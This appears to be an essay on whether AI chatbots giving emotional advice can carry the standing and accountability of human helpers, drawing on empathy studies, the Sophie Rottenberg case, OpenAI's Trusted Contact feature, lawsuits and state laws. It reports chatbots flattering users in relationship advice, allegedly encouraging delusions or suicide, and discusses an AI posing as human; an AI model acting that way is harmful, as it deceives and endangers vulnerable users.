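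R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites offend against the equality of persons. Everyone has an interest in being protected from disapproval, and hypocrites give their own interest more weight than that of the people they blame. On this view, anyone who blames others must also be willing to examine their own conduct. A chatbot has no conduct towards a brother to examine, and nothing obvious to lose if the sister blames it in return. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that AI systems can't have this kind of standing, because they only produce remarks for people to assess, whereas people keep track of what they and others are committed to.

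Other philosophers give standing less weight. Macalester Bell argues that a hypocrite's criticism can still be worth hearing. Yaure argues in *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* that when people dispute a critic's standing, they are really trying to reach a shared understanding of the wrong. If so, when the sister asks what a chatbot could possibly know about brothers, the chatbot can reasonably answer by showing that it understands her situation.

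*On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* (Ghezae, Yang and Yu, 2025) reports five studies that asked 1,316 Americans about critics' standing to blame others. In one story, a chef ignores a customer's request for very little salt, and a colleague blames him for not caring. Participants generally gave little standing to critics who had behaved badly themselves, and thought their blame less effective. Critics who had never had the chance to keep or break the rule still had high standing. Critics who admitted a past wrong and felt guilty about it regained some standing.

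That may be why peer counsellors do well to begin with their own failings. The findings also suggest that people might grant a chatbot standing by default, since it has no record of bad behaviour towards relatives. But the participants were judging human critics, and probably assumed that these critics cared about the rule. A chatbot should never claim to have a past like a peer's, because that would be a lie. It could instead tell the sister, "Some people who reveal a relative's secret say later that they enjoyed being the good child. Does that fit you at all?"

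Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* that AI systems should hold their users to account, as friends do when someone drinks too much or is rude to a waiter. Otherwise, they say, people may come to expect other humans to set no boundaries either. They suggest the AI could respond to bad behaviour by becoming less warm, refusing a request, or giving corrective feedback and prompting the user to reflect.

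Most helpers would accept feedback and questions as ordinary challenges. Becoming less warm is riskier. Lange and colleagues suggest it for users who seem unhealthily attached to the AI, but such a user may have nobody else to talk to that night. They recognise that a sudden change may be jarring and recommend explaining it briefly. But the AI risks nothing if it turns cold for a bad reason, whereas a friend would risk losing the friendship.

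### The same words from a human or an AI

If goodwill and standing matter to people, the same words should affect them differently when they think a person wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that another person had written it. Across the studies, people found replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. They felt less supported if they suspected that the human had used AI.

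*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 people. On average, people rated empathy 9.2 out of 10 when the reply was labelled as human and 8.5 when it was labelled as AI. The label had little effect on how well people felt understood, but more on whether the writer seemed to share their feelings and to care. A question such as "Did he know you were going to tell them?" depends mostly on understanding, so it may work almost as well coming from an AI.

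Those studies measured how people felt about sympathetic replies, whereas *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) examined how people responded to correction. In the study, 148 people took a programming tutorial in which Claude commented on their work, mixing encouragement with suggestions for improvement. The researchers told 50 of them that a human teaching assistant had written the comments. Those who believed this spent longer on the task than people who waited just as long for comments they knew were from an AI. The difference was moderate (0.61 standard deviations) and narrowly missed the significance threshold, which the researchers had made stricter because they were testing several outcomes.

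But 23 of the 50 didn't believe the teaching assistant was real, and they wrote simpler programs than people who knew the comments came from an AI. An AI advisor that posed as a human to gain authority would be dishonest, and might also do worse with anyone who realised it was an AI.

People may also resent criticism from an AI. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), some academics disliked having an AI question their judgment of a paper. Others ignored its comments because they were vague, which would also be a good reason to ignore a human's comments. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as expert advice than when it was unlabelled.

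Knowing that an AI wrote a reply doesn't always put people off. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew who had written each. In three studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose to hear from a human 57% to 62% of the time, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher. People who want a human may not feel the same benefit, since *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found an advantage for AI only among people who had chosen it.

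But labelling a reply as human didn't make it more persuasive in the quarrels Cheng's team studied. So people may feel better cared for by a human and work harder for one, but they don't seem to need a human to persuade them.

### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Sometimes talking is not enough, and a helper may need to bring someone to the person's side. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in health policy and who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had used ChatGPT as a therapist called Harry. She did not tell her parents, her best friend or her human therapist how bad things were. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop.

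ChatGPT recommended the 988 line to the journalist Laura Reiley's daughter, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. But unlike a 988 counsellor, ChatGPT had no duty to send help if she was in imminent danger, and no way to do so. Reiley believes ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

Reiley may be right, but nobody can know what her daughter would have done without it. Her daughter hid her suicidal thoughts from her human therapist, who had professional duties and could have tried to get her into hospital. Reiley suggested in The New York Times in 2025 that her daughter may have hidden them for fear of being sent there. If so, the daughter's case supports Trans Lifeline's argument against forced intervention.

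In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets a user name someone for ChatGPT to alert if it detects a serious risk to the user's safety. This gives an AI advisor a limited way to act. It also avoids some of the objections to sending the police, because the user agrees in advance and chooses who is alerted.

Few people may know that the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked colleagues who used ChatGPT whether they had been notified of it, and none had. A producer then opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked the chatbot about the feature, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee corrected it. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, which the producer was using. The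 company said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts, and that adoption was good, but gave no figures.

Psychologists who spoke to NPR had mixed views. Ursula Whiteside, who runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, said members had wanted something like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who had never told anyone, because people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden. The feature may therefore help someone like Rottenberg least. OpenAI could at least follow the advice of Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, and offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

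A chatbot can also send people to a service whose staff can act. The Irish youth organisation Spunout reports more of these referrals to its messaging service (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). The young people arrive in greater distress and take longer to calm, and workers who can't calm them contact the emergency services. Talking to a chatbot may have made some of them worse or delayed them in finding help, or chatbots may mainly refer the people in the worst state. Spunout's experience can't show which of these explanations apply.

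Either way, the chatbot's referral helped only because someone at Spunout was there to answer. NPR estimates from OpenAI's figures that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The US 988 line has averaged roughly 120,000 calls, texts and chats a week since 2022. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's users live all over the world, but helplines clearly couldn't answer everyone in that group.

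### Supervisors, courts and state laws

Supervision matters most when a helper overrides someone's wishes or criticises them harshly, because the person being helped may be unable to stop a mistake. Helplines can listen in on a volunteer, retrain them or ask them to leave. An AI company can record every conversation and replace a faulty model. In principle, it could therefore supervise its chatbot more closely than any helpline supervises its volunteers, but someone would have to read the conversations in time to protect users.

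Courts can also pressure the companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, as Florida had done in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue, and Reiley campaigns for the industry to change instead.

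Several states have passed laws on AI therapy or on companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. The table describes four early examples.

| State | What the law requires | What can happen to a company that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may use AI for supporting tasks such as administration | A fine of up to $10,000 per violation |
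| Nevada (2025) | Companies may not present AI as able to provide mental health care | A fine of up to $15,000 per violation |
| New York (in force since November 2025) | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for suicidal users and remind people that they are not talking to a human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for suicidal users, and remind those known to be children to take breaks | An injured user can sue for damages |

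None of these laws requires a company to have a person read a conversation or send help. They would also do little for the sister, because the Illinois law exempts peer support and self-help material, and a court is unlikely to award damages for advice that prolonged a quarrel. Companies therefore have much stronger legal reasons to prevent their worst replies about suicide than to stop everyday flattery. The findings of Transluce and Anthropic fit this pattern, since the newest models rarely endorse suicide but flattery is still common in advice on relationships. Companies also have other reasons to put suicide first, including the greater harm involved.

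### The case for advice from nobody in particular

Defenders of AI advice can reply that human helpers are often barely accountable to the people they help. A Samaritans caller doesn't know the volunteer's surname, and the volunteer never learns whether the conversation did harm. Anonymous commenters on r/AmItheAsshole can break up a marriage. Human helpers can also treat callers badly, as the monitoring of American crisis lines showed. An AI company has more money than a volunteer to compensate people, and a chat log is better evidence than a caller's memory.

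Their best argument is that some people would otherwise tell nobody. The psychotherapist MacDonald (2026) points out in *Why young people are turning to AI for support* that a chatbot "does not look shocked" and won't tell a young person's parents. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports an American survey in which 19.2% of young people used chatbots when they felt sad, nervous or stressed. Of those aged 12 to 21 who did so, 63.3% told no one, according to *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health* (Moen, 2026). Caroline Harroe, who runs the British suicide prevention charity Harmless, wants severe penalties for negligent technology companies. But she argues in *The Question Isn't Why People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* (2026) that the more troubling question is why a chatbot seems to be the only listener available.

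These arguments show that not all advice needs a named person behind it. Helplines have worked without surnames for decades, and callers often value that. But an anonymous volunteer can still fetch a supervisor or, on many lines, send an ambulance. A lawsuit, by contrast, comes only after the harm has happened and someone has discovered it.

Speaking freely to a chatbot can help a great deal if it leads the person to talk to someone else, but it may also give them a reason not to. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more reassuring English study. Nearly 3% of adolescents had turned to chatbots for mental health support, with higher use among vulnerable groups, and the chatbots seemed to add to their usual sources of help rather than replace them. This overall pattern can hide exceptions, though, and Rottenberg was using a chatbot alongside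 a therapist.

### The rules that still need a person

Most of the rules an AI advisor can follow don't depend on an accountable person. If a model asks the sister whether her brother wanted his debts kept secret, acknowledges that she is hurt, suggests how he might see it or asks permission before objecting, she can correct the model at once, so it matters little whether the advisor is a person. If the model gives a conditional verdict, she can check the condition against what she knows.

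Four other things that human helpers do depend more on people, as the table shows.

| What the helper does | What it depends on | What an AI system can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a flat verdict on someone's conduct | Someone who can answer for a mistake | Give reasons, and say which facts would change the answer |
| Criticises from shared experience | Having been through it and admitting one's own part | Report what other people have said about it |
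| Refers someone to a crisis service | People there with the time and means to help | Ask about suicide, name the service and help the person contact it |
| Sends help against someone's wishes | A person who makes the decision, and others who review it | Alert a contact whom the user chose in advance |

An accountable person is most clearly needed when a helper overrides someone's wishes. A mistake can send armed police to somebody who did not ask for them. ChatGPT has a billion or more weekly users, so an automatic system would be certain to make mistakes. If it wrongly judged one in 10,000 of those users to be in imminent danger, it would send help to at least 100,000 people a week who did not need it. A person should therefore make each of these decisions and have to justify it afterwards, as 988 requires of its counsellors.

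An AI advisor should also be as open at the start of a conversation as the workers at Stop It Now! are. It should say who might read the conversation, whom it can alert, and that it can't send anyone itself.
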